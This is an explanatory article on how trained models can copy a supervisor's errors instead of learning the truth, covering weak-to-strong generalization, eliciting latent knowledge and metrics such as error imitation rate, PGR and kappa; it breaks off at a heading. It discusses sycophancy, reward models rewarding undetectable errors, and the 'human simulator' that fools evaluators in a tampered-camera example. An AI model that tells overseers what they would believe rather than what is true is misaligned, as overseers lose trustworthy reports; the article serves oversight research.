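# Detecting when a model agrees more with its supervisor than with the truth

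## What does it mean for a model to follow its supervisor and not the truth?

A machine-learning model learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match a target. Very often the target is a judgement made by a person or another model. For example, a doctor marks scans as healthy or diseased, a programmer marks code as correct or faulty, or a large language model grades the answers of a smaller one. The *supervisor* is the person or model that supplies these judgements, and the *student* is the model that learns from them. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, regardless of what the doctor wrote down.

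Supervisors make mistakes, so a student can learn either to answer the question correctly or to predict the supervisor's answer. Both produce the same outputs wherever the supervisor is right.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, distinguish the probability that an event happens, the probability that an annotator picks it and the probability that another model assigns to it. A student model estimates whichever one its training targets contain. They tested this on credit-card complaints to a US consumer agency, where the task was to forecast whether the customer would get money back. An older, simpler model served as supervisor. One student learned from that model's probabilities for 64,000 complaints, and another learned from what the card companies had actually decided. On 10,000 later complaints, the loss from wrong decisions was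 90.0 units per thousand complaints for the supervisor, 89.6 for its student and 82.7 for the student trained on real outcomes. Each student comes from a single training run, so the exact gap between the two is uncertain, but the supervisor's student clearly performed at about the same level as the supervisor.

### How a supervisor's opinion gets into a model

The supervisor influences the student most directly by writing a label, or answer, for each example. Training then penalises the student for giving any other answer.

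Ratings can also teach a model falsehoods, but less directly. To turn a language model into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare several responses to the same request, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model. If raters tend to prefer a certain kind of false statement, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the assistant, even though nobody told the assistant that the statement was true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) write that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their misconceptions, and a model trained for high ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. They attribute both problems to the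 training objective rather than the model's ability, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix them.

Lastly, a model can follow its supervisor during a conversation. For example, a user writes "I think the answer is B", and the model's answer moves towards B. The user is acting as a kind of supervisor, even though the model isn't being trained at that moment. A user's opinion can be good evidence, so some movement may be reasonable, but moving further than the evidence warrants is called *sycophancy*. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) note that assistants tend to agree with users' misconceptions, and they suspect that too much reliance on human feedback is the cause. If so, models learn the habit from human ratings during training.

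Training labels can also teach a model to follow its supervisor and not the truth. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels produced by much smaller models. Ordinarily, the large model closed about a fifth of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it could reach by training on true answers. When they added the supervisor's label to every prompt, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" (or "incorrect"), it closed only 0.2% of the gap. This test was extreme by design, since the stated opinion always matched the training label and repeating it was the easiest way to get a perfect score.

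### Random and systematic errors

A student model can't learn to predict its supervisor's mistakes if they are random. Suppose a tired reviewer looks at 100 correct programs and marks 20 of them as faulty, with nothing in the programs to predict which 20. The best guess for every program is then "correct", because 80 of the 100 labels say so. A student that makes this guess, rather than memorising the examples, is right about all 100 programs, while its supervisor was right about only 80.

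Now suppose that the reviewer distrusts recursion (a function that calls itself) and rejects the 20 programs that use it. The reviewer is again 80% accurate, but this time the labels can be predicted from the programs. A student that learns the rule matches all 100 labels but is wrong on 20 programs, and it will also reject recursive programs the reviewer never saw. Unlike the tired reviewer's *random* errors, these errors are *systematic*, meaning they follow a pattern.

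A student can learn the right answers even when its supervisor's errors follow a pattern. The experiments in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) included false labels on handwritten digits that favoured particular wrong digits. The networks learned the right answers as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any other. The student may learn the supervisor's errors when the same wrong answer outnumbers the right one within a group of items that the student can recognise.

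A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what its student will learn. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues compared errors the student could reproduce with random errors, using simple classifiers that read a language model's internal features on science questions. In the first test, the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all of its answers. The student barely improved on the supervisor. In the second, they flipped some of the true answers at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's, and the student became far more accurate than its labels.

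Sudjianto and Burakov give the arithmetic for a linear model. The student's expected squared error, above that of the best possible predictor, is

δᵀΣδ + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

where δ is the supervisor's systematic error, Σ describes how the inputs vary together, τ² is the variance of the supervisor's random error, d is the number of input variables and n the number of training examples. Only the second term contains n. With the values from their simulation (d = 5, τ² = 0.7) it falls from 0.167 at 27 examples to 0.014 at 250, while the first term stays at 0.238 however many examples the supervisor labels.

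Real systematic errors tend to look like plausible shortcuts. Mallen and colleagues deliberately built false labels like this. In one task, the goal is to judge whether a first sentence implies or contradicts a second. The false labels depend only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", a shortcut that earlier researchers had found in human-made data. In an addition task, a sum counts as correct under the false rule if its first digit is one too high. Whether a student can learn such a rule also depends on the student. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), it inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

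### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the problem its best-known form. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond still appears to be there. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. But a predictor that gets such a video right must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, because the tampering produces the picture, and in this limited sense the system "knows" that the diamond is gone.

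The natural remedy is to add a second output to the network, a *reporter*, which uses the same computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train the reporter on simple scenarios, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it will answer equally well where people cannot. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's internal account of events into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the plan and the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer. Both are always right in the simple scenarios. If the diamond is gone but the plan has made the camera show it in place, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

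One reason to expect the translator is that the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and putting that into words may be the shortest path to a good answer. But Christiano and colleagues argue that imitating people can be simpler. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They suppose that people see only rough counts of live cells and have names for the objects they make out. A translator must store the exact cell pattern behind every named object. A simulator needs only people's rules of thumb for how the objects behave, so it can become simpler than the translator as the patterns get larger. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still relies on this distinction in proposing to train models on judgements of varying quality.

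### Ten items

Following the supervisor can differ only slightly from following the truth. Suppose a supervisor checks ten programs by running each on a few ordinary inputs. This catches most faults but misses any that appear only when the input is empty. Programs 4 and 9 have such a fault.

| Program | Ground truth | Supervisor's label | Model that reports the truth | Model that predicts the supervisor |
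|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | faulty | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| 3 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| **4** | **faulty** | **correct** | **faulty** | **correct** |
| 5 | faulty | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| 6 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 7 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 8 | faulty | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| **9** | **faulty** | **correct** | **faulty** | **correct** |
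| 10 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | – | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agreement with supervisor | 8 of 10 | – | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The last two columns differ only in rows 4 and 9. If the developers train on the other eight programs, both models get a perfect score, so the data doesn't favour either one. If they train on all ten, the truthful model loses two points for its correct answers in rows 4 and 9.

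*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of each case. When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is an "evaluation simulator", the paper's broader term for the human simulator. When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the method has no preference among models that perform equally well. The first theorem assumes a perfect learner, but real students see limited data and fit it imperfectly, so they can be more accurate than their labels. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely a simulator is.

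Christiano and colleagues concede that, strictly, the translator needs a training set with no systematic error, but they treat bad labels as the lesser problem. Developers could penalise only those answers that a person is confident are wrong, have a second model point out grounds for doubt, and recheck the few examples with an unusually large influence on the result. If training already favoured the translator, a small number of errors would not change that. By their account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described the same difficulty earlier, is more concerned about the errors themselves, because a powerful enough learner will always fit the labels best by modelling the person who gave them.

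The table also shows why high agreement alone proves nothing. The truthful model agrees with the supervisor on eight programs. A model that passed programs 4 and 9 and wrongly rejected 1 and 3 would also agree on eight, but it would be right on only six. A student that always agrees with the supervisor is exactly as accurate as the supervisor, but the supervisor's accuracy may be unknown. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues found that their students' agreement rate with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Those students must have agreed with some of the supervisor's errors, but the researchers could conclude this only because they had the true answers.

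Even a wrong answer on program 4 would not show how the student arrived at it. Friedl and colleagues distinguish *truthfulness*, giving the true answer, from *honesty*, giving the answer that is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. The student could be honest and still miss the empty-input fault, and with only two possible answers, its mistake would look the same as one copied from the supervisor.

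### Where nobody can fill in the second column

All of this depends on the "ground truth" column. A patient engineer could fill it in for ten short programs, but perhaps nobody could for a million lines of intricate code written by a model more capable than its reviewers. The rows that matter most are those where the reviewers would make mistakes without noticing, and adding more labels from the same reviewers would repeat those mistakes.

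Research runs into the same obstacle. Mallen and colleagues point out that in a field where experts really do struggle, researchers have nothing to measure progress against. Researchers therefore choose questions with known answers, give the student a deliberately poor supervisor and keep the true answers back for scoring. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues warn that their own version of this setup may make the problem look too easy. Language models train on so much human writing that they get a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, but they get very little at predicting a small model's mistakes. A student that fails to copy a small model's errors might still copy a person's easily.

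## Which numbers show the divergence when the right answers are known?

Suppose researchers have the true answers to 1,000 yes/no questions. The supervisor is right on 800 of them (80% accuracy), the student it trained is right on 850 (85% accuracy), and the two give the same answer on 900 (90% *agreement*). The student therefore agrees with its supervisor more often than with the truth.

With yes/no questions, we can also calculate from these three percentages how many errors the supervisor and student share. The supervisor made 200 errors and the student 150, or 350 in total. They disagree on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is wrong on each. The other 250 errors are on questions they both got wrong, with two errors per question, so they were both wrong on 125 questions.

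| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 775 (77.5%) | 25 (2.5%) | 800 |
| Supervisor wrong | 75 (7.5%) | 125 (12.5%) | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The "supervisor wrong" row gives two more numbers. The *error imitation rate* is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats, here 125 of 200, or 62.5%. The *correction rate* is the share on which the student gives the true answer, here 75 of 200, or 37.5%. As formulas, with P for the share of questions and a vertical bar for "among those where":

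agreement = P(student = supervisor)

accuracy = P(student = truth)

error imitation rate = P(student = supervisor | supervisor ≠ truth)

correction rate = P(student = truth | supervisor ≠ truth)

### Why only the supervisor's errors count

Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with the supervisor and agreeing with the truth are the same thing. These questions therefore add equally to agreement and accuracy:

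agreement = P(all three match) + P(student repeats the supervisor's error)

accuracy = P(all three match) + P(student corrects the supervisor's error)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared term:

agreement − accuracy = P(student repeats the supervisor's error) − P(student corrects it)

A student agrees more with its supervisor than with the truth exactly when it repeats more of the supervisor's errors than it corrects. In the example, the student repeated the supervisor's error on 12.5% of questions and corrected it on 7.5%, so its agreement (90%) is 5 percentage points higher than its accuracy (85%). The 25 questions that only the student got wrong don't affect this gap, because they lower agreement and accuracy equally. The gap can also be negative, as in a few of the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, where agreement fell below the student's accuracy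 once they rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how often the supervisor is wrong:

agreement − accuracy = (1 − supervisor's accuracy) × (error imitation rate − correction rate)

If the supervisor is right 99% of the time, a student that copies every error has a gap of only one percentage point. Its error imitation rate is 100%, so that rate is better for comparing students of different supervisors.

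With more than two possible answers, the student can also replace the supervisor's error with a different wrong answer. The identity still holds, but the three percentages no longer determine the imitation rate. In the example, it could be anywhere from 50% to 62.5%. It can't be below 50%, because the student and supervisor can both be right on at most 800 questions, so at least 100 of their 900 matching answers are wrong. Researchers who have the individual answers can count the shared errors directly.

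Evaluators should measure agreement and accuracy on questions the student did not train on. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (Schonfeld and Wisnia, 2026) uses a measure similar to agreement minus accuracy. For neural networks, it is accuracy on the noisy training labels minus accuracy on held-out data. A network that has memorised random labelling errors has a large gap on this measure, even though it has learned nothing about the supervisor that would carry over to a new question.

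### How much of the possible gain the student achieved

Burns and colleagues compare the student with a *ceiling model*, the same student trained on true answers. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling model's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the ceiling model is right 95% of the time, the PGR in the example is (85 − 80) / (95 − 80), or one third. A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as the ceiling model.

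A student that always agrees with its supervisor has a PGR of 0, but a low PGR doesn't show that the student is copying. The top of the fraction equals the errors the student corrects minus the new errors it makes, here 7.5% − 2.5%. Very different students can have the same difference. All three below are right on 85% of the questions:

| Student | Supervisor's errors corrected (% of all questions) | New errors (% of all questions) | Agreement | Error imitation rate | PGR |
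|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no new errors | 5% | 0% | 95% | 75% | 1/3 |
| The example | 7.5% | 2.5% | 90% | 62.5% | 1/3 |
| Repeats no errors | 20% | 15% | 65% | 0% | 1/3 |

PGR also becomes unstable when the ceiling model is barely better than the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor scores 80%, the ceiling model 81% and the student 80.5%, for a PGR of 0.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, five more right answers from the student would raise PGR to 1, and five fewer would lower it to 0. With a ceiling of 95%, the same five questions would change PGR by only about 0.03. If the ceiling model does worse than the supervisor, PGR is meaningless. With the same supervisor, a ceiling of 79% and a student score of 78% give a PGR of 2.

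The ceiling model may not be the best reference, because it misses some questions that the supervisor gets right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained students on 15 language tasks. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, their students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of 0.46. The researchers estimate that a student could reach 89.2% by also making full use of what the supervisor knew, and using that as the ceiling lowers the PGR to 0.33. Reaching 89.2% would require knowing whether to trust the supervisor or the ceiling model on each question, so it is more an ideal than a realistic target.

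A student can have a good PGR even if the supervisor wasn't worth using. Developers often have a small set of true answers, and training the student on those alone might work better. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds an "outperforming ratio", which compares the error of a student trained on the true answers with the error of one trained on the supervisor's labels. If 200 true answers were enough to get the example's student to 88%, the supervisor's labels would be the worse choice despite the positive PGR. For several supervisors, *Accuracy Is Not Value* distinguishes beating their combined labels, beating the best single supervisor and matching a student trained on true answers, and proves that these do not imply one another.

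### Copying or shared difficulty?

An imitation rate of 62.5% may overstate how many of its supervisor's errors the student learned, because the student might have got some of those questions wrong anyway. If the two made their errors independently, the student would still be wrong on 15% of the questions its supervisor got wrong, the same as its error rate on all questions.

But 15% is too low a baseline, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Wording can be ambiguous, and a common misconception can make one wrong answer attractive to everyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random picks would match one third of the time. Having the same developer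 added only about two percentage points to the agreement rate. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

The ceiling model gives a much better baseline. It has the same design and the same pretraining as the student, but it has never seen the supervisor's labels. Suppose it repeats 20% of the supervisor's errors, or 40 questions. The student repeats 125, so the excess is 85 questions:

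excess imitation = 62.5% − 20% = 42.5 percentage points

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) makes this kind of comparison separately for the questions a teacher gets right and those it gets wrong. It studies distillation, in which a student learns to match a teacher model's output probabilities. One control model starts from the same weights as the teacher but is trained on the true labels in a different order. Another is trained like the student, but with a "teacher" that always gives every answer the same probability. The second control shows how much of the student's improvement comes from the form of the training rather than from the teacher.

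In the example, the student agrees with the supervisor on 775 of the 800 questions the supervisor got right, or 96.9%. The ceiling model shares 40 of its 50 errors with the supervisor and makes the other 10 on these 800 questions, so it agrees on 790, or 98.8%. Training on the supervisor's labels raised agreement by 42.5 points where the supervisor was wrong and lowered it by 1.9 points where the supervisor was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues call a larger increase in agreement on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers "negative asymmetric transfer", and often found it where students had clearly taken on their teachers' behaviour. Some of this asymmetry is expected, because agreement in the example could rise above the ceiling model's by at most 1.2 points where the supervisor is right, but by up to 80 points where it is wrong.

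Comparing the student with the ceiling model may also overstate how much the student copies the supervisor. The ceiling model's true labels teach it to avoid the supervisor's mistakes, while the student learns from worse data. Another control could be a student trained on true answers with 20% of them flipped at random, as in the earlier test by Burns and colleagues. If that control repeated 30% of the supervisor's errors, 10 of the 42.5 points could come from worse labels alone. The other 32.5 points would be better evidence that the original student had learned a pattern in the supervisor's errors.

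Another option is to look for errors that only one supervisor makes. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained five kinds of small model to recognise particles at a collider, each kind from six different teachers. The students copied even mistakes that only their own teacher made. General difficulty probably doesn't explain those mistakes, since the other teachers got the same examples right.

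*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for tempting wrong answers instead. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. This helps with multiple-choice tests but not with yes/no questions, where any two wrong answers are identical. The paper's baseline also uses the two models' overall error rates to estimate how often both are wrong, which treats all questions as equally hard. The ceiling model accounts for both tempting wrong answers and differences in difficulty.

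### Correcting agreement for chance

Researchers often want a single number for how similar two models are, and raw agreement is misleading because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. *Cohen's kappa*, a measure from the social sciences, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ is 0 when two judges agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. Its value depends on how chance agreement is defined. The usual version calculates it from how often each judge gives each answer. If the student and the supervisor each say "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (90 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.80. But this version still gives them a higher score for both being accurate.

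Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, apply kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, and call the result *error consistency*. Expected agreement is then the chance that two independent judges with these accuracies are both right or both wrong:

expected agreement = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

κ = (0.90 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.66

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more concrete meaning. If a student copies its supervisor on a randomly chosen share of the questions, answers the rest independently, and is as accurate as the supervisor overall, κ equals the share it copied. If their accuracies differ, κ has to be corrected to give that share. For yes/no questions, the corrected value is the student's accuracy where the supervisor is right minus its accuracy where the supervisor is wrong. In the example,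 this is 96.9% − 37.5%, or about 59%.

"Copying" is not literal here. The same subtraction gives 98.8% − 80%, or about 19 percentage points, for the ceiling model, which had no labels to copy. Geirhos and colleagues likewise found that image-recognition networks were more consistent with one another than people were, although the networks had not learned from each other's answers.

Kappa is also hard to compare across models with different accuracies. A supervisor with 200 errors and a ceiling model with 50 can share at most 50 errors, so their κ can't exceed 0.35. Their actual κ is only 0.26, even though the supervisor also made 40 of the ceiling model's 50 errors. If either one is always right, κ is 0 regardless of the other's answers. Klein and colleagues suggest choosing test items so that the reference judge is right on exactly half of them. Here, that means keeping all 200 of the supervisor's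 errors and randomly drawing 200 of its right answers. The student's κ is then about 0.59, the same as the copying share.

Goel and colleagues point out two other problems with error consistency. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Their *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA) keeps the formula for κ but changes both of its inputs:

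observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right option, and k is the number of options. Observed agreement is now the chance that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The formula includes 1/(k − 1) because two independent wrong answers may differ. For yes/no questions with all probabilities at 0 or 1, CAPA equals error consistency, so the example again gives 0.66.

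Goel and colleagues illustrate the difference between error consistency and CAPA with two models and two questions. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Both models pick it each time, so error consistency is 1. CAPA is only 0.21, because observed agreement is 0.61 and expected agreement is about 0.51.

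CAPA uses more information, but its score depends on confidence as well as similarity. Take two identical copies of a model that is right on 80% of yes/no questions and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Observed agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, expected agreement is 0.56, and CAPA is only 0.26. A student with low confidence could therefore match its supervisor's answer on every question and still get a low score. CAPA suits comparisons among many models on multiple-choice tests, but the imitation rate and its excess over the ceiling model are easier to interpret when looking for copied errors.

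### When one average covers different errors

Even the imitation rate is an average over different kinds of errors. Suppose half of the supervisor's 200 errors, like those of the biased reviewer in the previous section, involve programs that use recursion. A student that repeats all 100 of these and 25 of the others has an imitation rate of 62.5%. So does a student that repeats 62 of one kind and 63 of the other. The first student has probably learned the supervisor's rule about recursion, but we would see this only by calculating a separate rate for each kind of program.

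Errors in opposite directions can cancel completely. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes this problem in methods for lowering the inflated scores of models that saw test questions during training. If a method lowers the score too much on half of the questions and too little on the other half, the average can look perfect even though the score is wrong on every question. In the same way, a student that repeats all 100 recursion errors and corrects the other 100 has agreement equal to its accuracy, so the gap is zero even though the student follows its supervisor completely on one kind of program.

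The supervisor's average error can also be misleading, because a student may inherit some errors and filter out others. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two cases where the supervisors have the same average squared error, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Splitting the errors into kinds leaves fewer in each group, which makes the rates less precise. An imitation rate near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 percentage points with 200 supervisor errors, and about ±21 points with 20. Kappa is noisy too. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test questions many times with repeats allowed, recalculating the number each time and reporting the middle 95% of the results. This accounts for chance in which questions were on the test, but not for variation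 between training runs. Measuring that variation requires training the student more than once. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ten students for each teacher and setting.

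## How far do strong students copy a weak supervisor's mistakes?

Much of the evidence on this question builds on an experiment by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a small language model supervises a much larger one in place of a person. For each task, the researchers trained the small model on the true answers to half of the examples. The small model then labelled the other half, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels.

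All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. The supervisor has learned the right task but makes mistakes because it isn't very good at it. These mistakes depend on the question, so a student could in principle learn to predict them.

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR after ordinary training |
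|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | The answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a statement follows from a text | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when student and supervisor were closer in size |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

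Students were more accurate than their supervisors in nearly every setting, so they didn't copy every mistake. But they usually fell well short of the ceiling model. PGR rose with student size on the language tasks but fell in chess, where some large students with very weak supervisors were worse at the puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training.

The reward-modelling result means something different from the other two because its "true answers" are the raters' preferences. Even the ceiling model learned people's opinions, and the student had to recover them from a small model's poor imitation.

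### Students copy more as training goes on

With unlimited data, a student trained only to fit its supervisor's labels should reproduce them exactly. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified setting, where training on biased labels doesn't converge on the right answers no matter how many labels there are. Real students see limited data, so it matters how closely they match the supervisor's labels by the time training stops.

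Burns and colleagues measured the students' accuracy against the true answers throughout training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new questions. Ordinary overfitting can't explain the fall, because it comes from memorising examples seen many times.

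Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires true answers. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out examples captured only about a third of the possible improvement.

The trained students shared some of their supervisors' errors on all three kinds of task, but larger students shared fewer. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger network has more capacity to fit its labels, including the wrong ones. The trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong. They suggest that a large pretrained model has trouble fitting a small model's errors from limited data.

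In chess, though, a student can avoid its supervisor's bad move and play a different bad one. This may partly explain why larger chess students agreed less with their supervisors but still recovered a smaller share of the gap.

A student can also retain information that its answers don't reflect. The researchers used true answers to fit a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to students trained on the supervisor's labels. On a subset of the language tasks, these probes were right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the students themselves. Probes on the original model, before any training on the task, reached 72%, and full training on true answers reached 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though the students' output still repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

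### Rewarding the student for confidence

If the student often has a better answer than its supervisor, training could let it keep that answer. Burns and colleagues tried this with a *confidence loss*, which replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 70% chance of being correct and the student gives it 20%. The student's answer rounds to 0, meaning "faulty". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Ordinary training would move the student's estimate towards 0.7, but training on this target makes the student slightly more confident that the program is faulty.

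Over the first fifth of training, the researchers raised α from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the rest, so the student at first learned from the supervisor. They also set the rounding threshold so that half of the answers in each batch rounded up. This setting suits datasets with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers but would need adjusting for others.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer errors. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also strengthens any answer the student is confident about, even a wrong one.

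Other tasks needed other methods. In chess, training a chain of models helped, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one. This did little for language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot responses, without the ratings, which raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using a supervisor of half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and a student of eight billion (Llama 3 8B). The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average improvement could easily be chance (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly these sizes, so the two results are consistent. EleutherAI also tried having the student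 relabel its own training data and, separately, dropping the 10% of examples where a probe disagreed most with the supervisor, but neither helped consistently.

### Mistakes that are easier to learn

A small model's errors may be unusually hard to copy. To test this, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels by flipping true answers in different patterns, keeping each set exactly as accurate as the small model's labels. When they flipped the answers to the longest questions, students learned the pattern much faster than they learned the small model's errors. When they flipped answers at random, students often kept getting more accurate throughout training. The final results varied widely between patterns.

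The confidence loss helped little on average when copying was easiest. In the extreme test described earlier, where every prompt included the supervisor's label, it raised the average PGR only from 0.002 to 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, though it helped more on several individual tasks. One likely reason for the poor average is that the student learns to repeat the label early in training, while α is still small, so when the loss later rewards the student's confident answers, it reinforces the supervisor's labels.

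*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied a more natural kind of systematic error. One of its four image datasets shows water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. In 5% of the training photos, the background doesn't match, for example when a water bird is on land. A supervisor trained on these photos can learn to judge the bird partly by its background. The student then trains on new photos labeled by the supervisor.

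Students trained on such a supervisor's labels still beat it when their own photos had the same imbalance. Their advantage shrank as the researchers added more of the rare photos, up to an even split. Balancing the data is a common remedy for this kind of shortcut, but here the supervisor provides the labels. The supervisor is probably least reliable on the rare photos, so adding them also adds wrong labels that follow a pattern.

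Liu and colleagues partly fixed this by retraining the student on the photos it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises it less for confidently rejecting a label. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the bird photos, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose by 21% in relative terms. When the supervisor had learned the shortcut, the selected photos included fewer of the rare ones, so some of the improvement came from discarding examples the supervisor was likely to get wrong. Selecting by the supervisor's confidence worked less well in experiments by Burns and colleagues. It helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

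### Do students learn more from supervisors unlike themselves?

Goel and colleagues tested whether the similarity between a supervisor and its student predicts how much the student improves. They paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained the students with the confidence loss on 15 of the same language tasks. Before training, they measured each pair's similarity with CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of agreement. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement.

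Much of this correlation reflects differences in starting accuracy, because a student that starts far behind its supervisor can improve a lot just by catching up. On average, the students started 4.1 percentage points behind their supervisors and finished 3.3 points ahead, so more than half of the improvement only brought them level. After adjusting for the difference in starting accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, which means that similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues note that they haven't shown that dissimilarity causes the gain. Showing this would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable.

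Copying can be seen more directly on the questions where the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time, so they copied the supervisor's error on the other 28.1%. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students were right only 42.2% of the time.

The students were given only the supervisor's labels, not the true answers, yet they usually agreed with the ceiling model rather than the supervisor. They did so 72% of the time when the ceiling model was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong. Part of their apparent resistance to the supervisor's errors is therefore a general tendency to disagree with the supervisor, though the difference between the two rates shows that they had some ability to tell the cases apart.

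### An automated search for better methods

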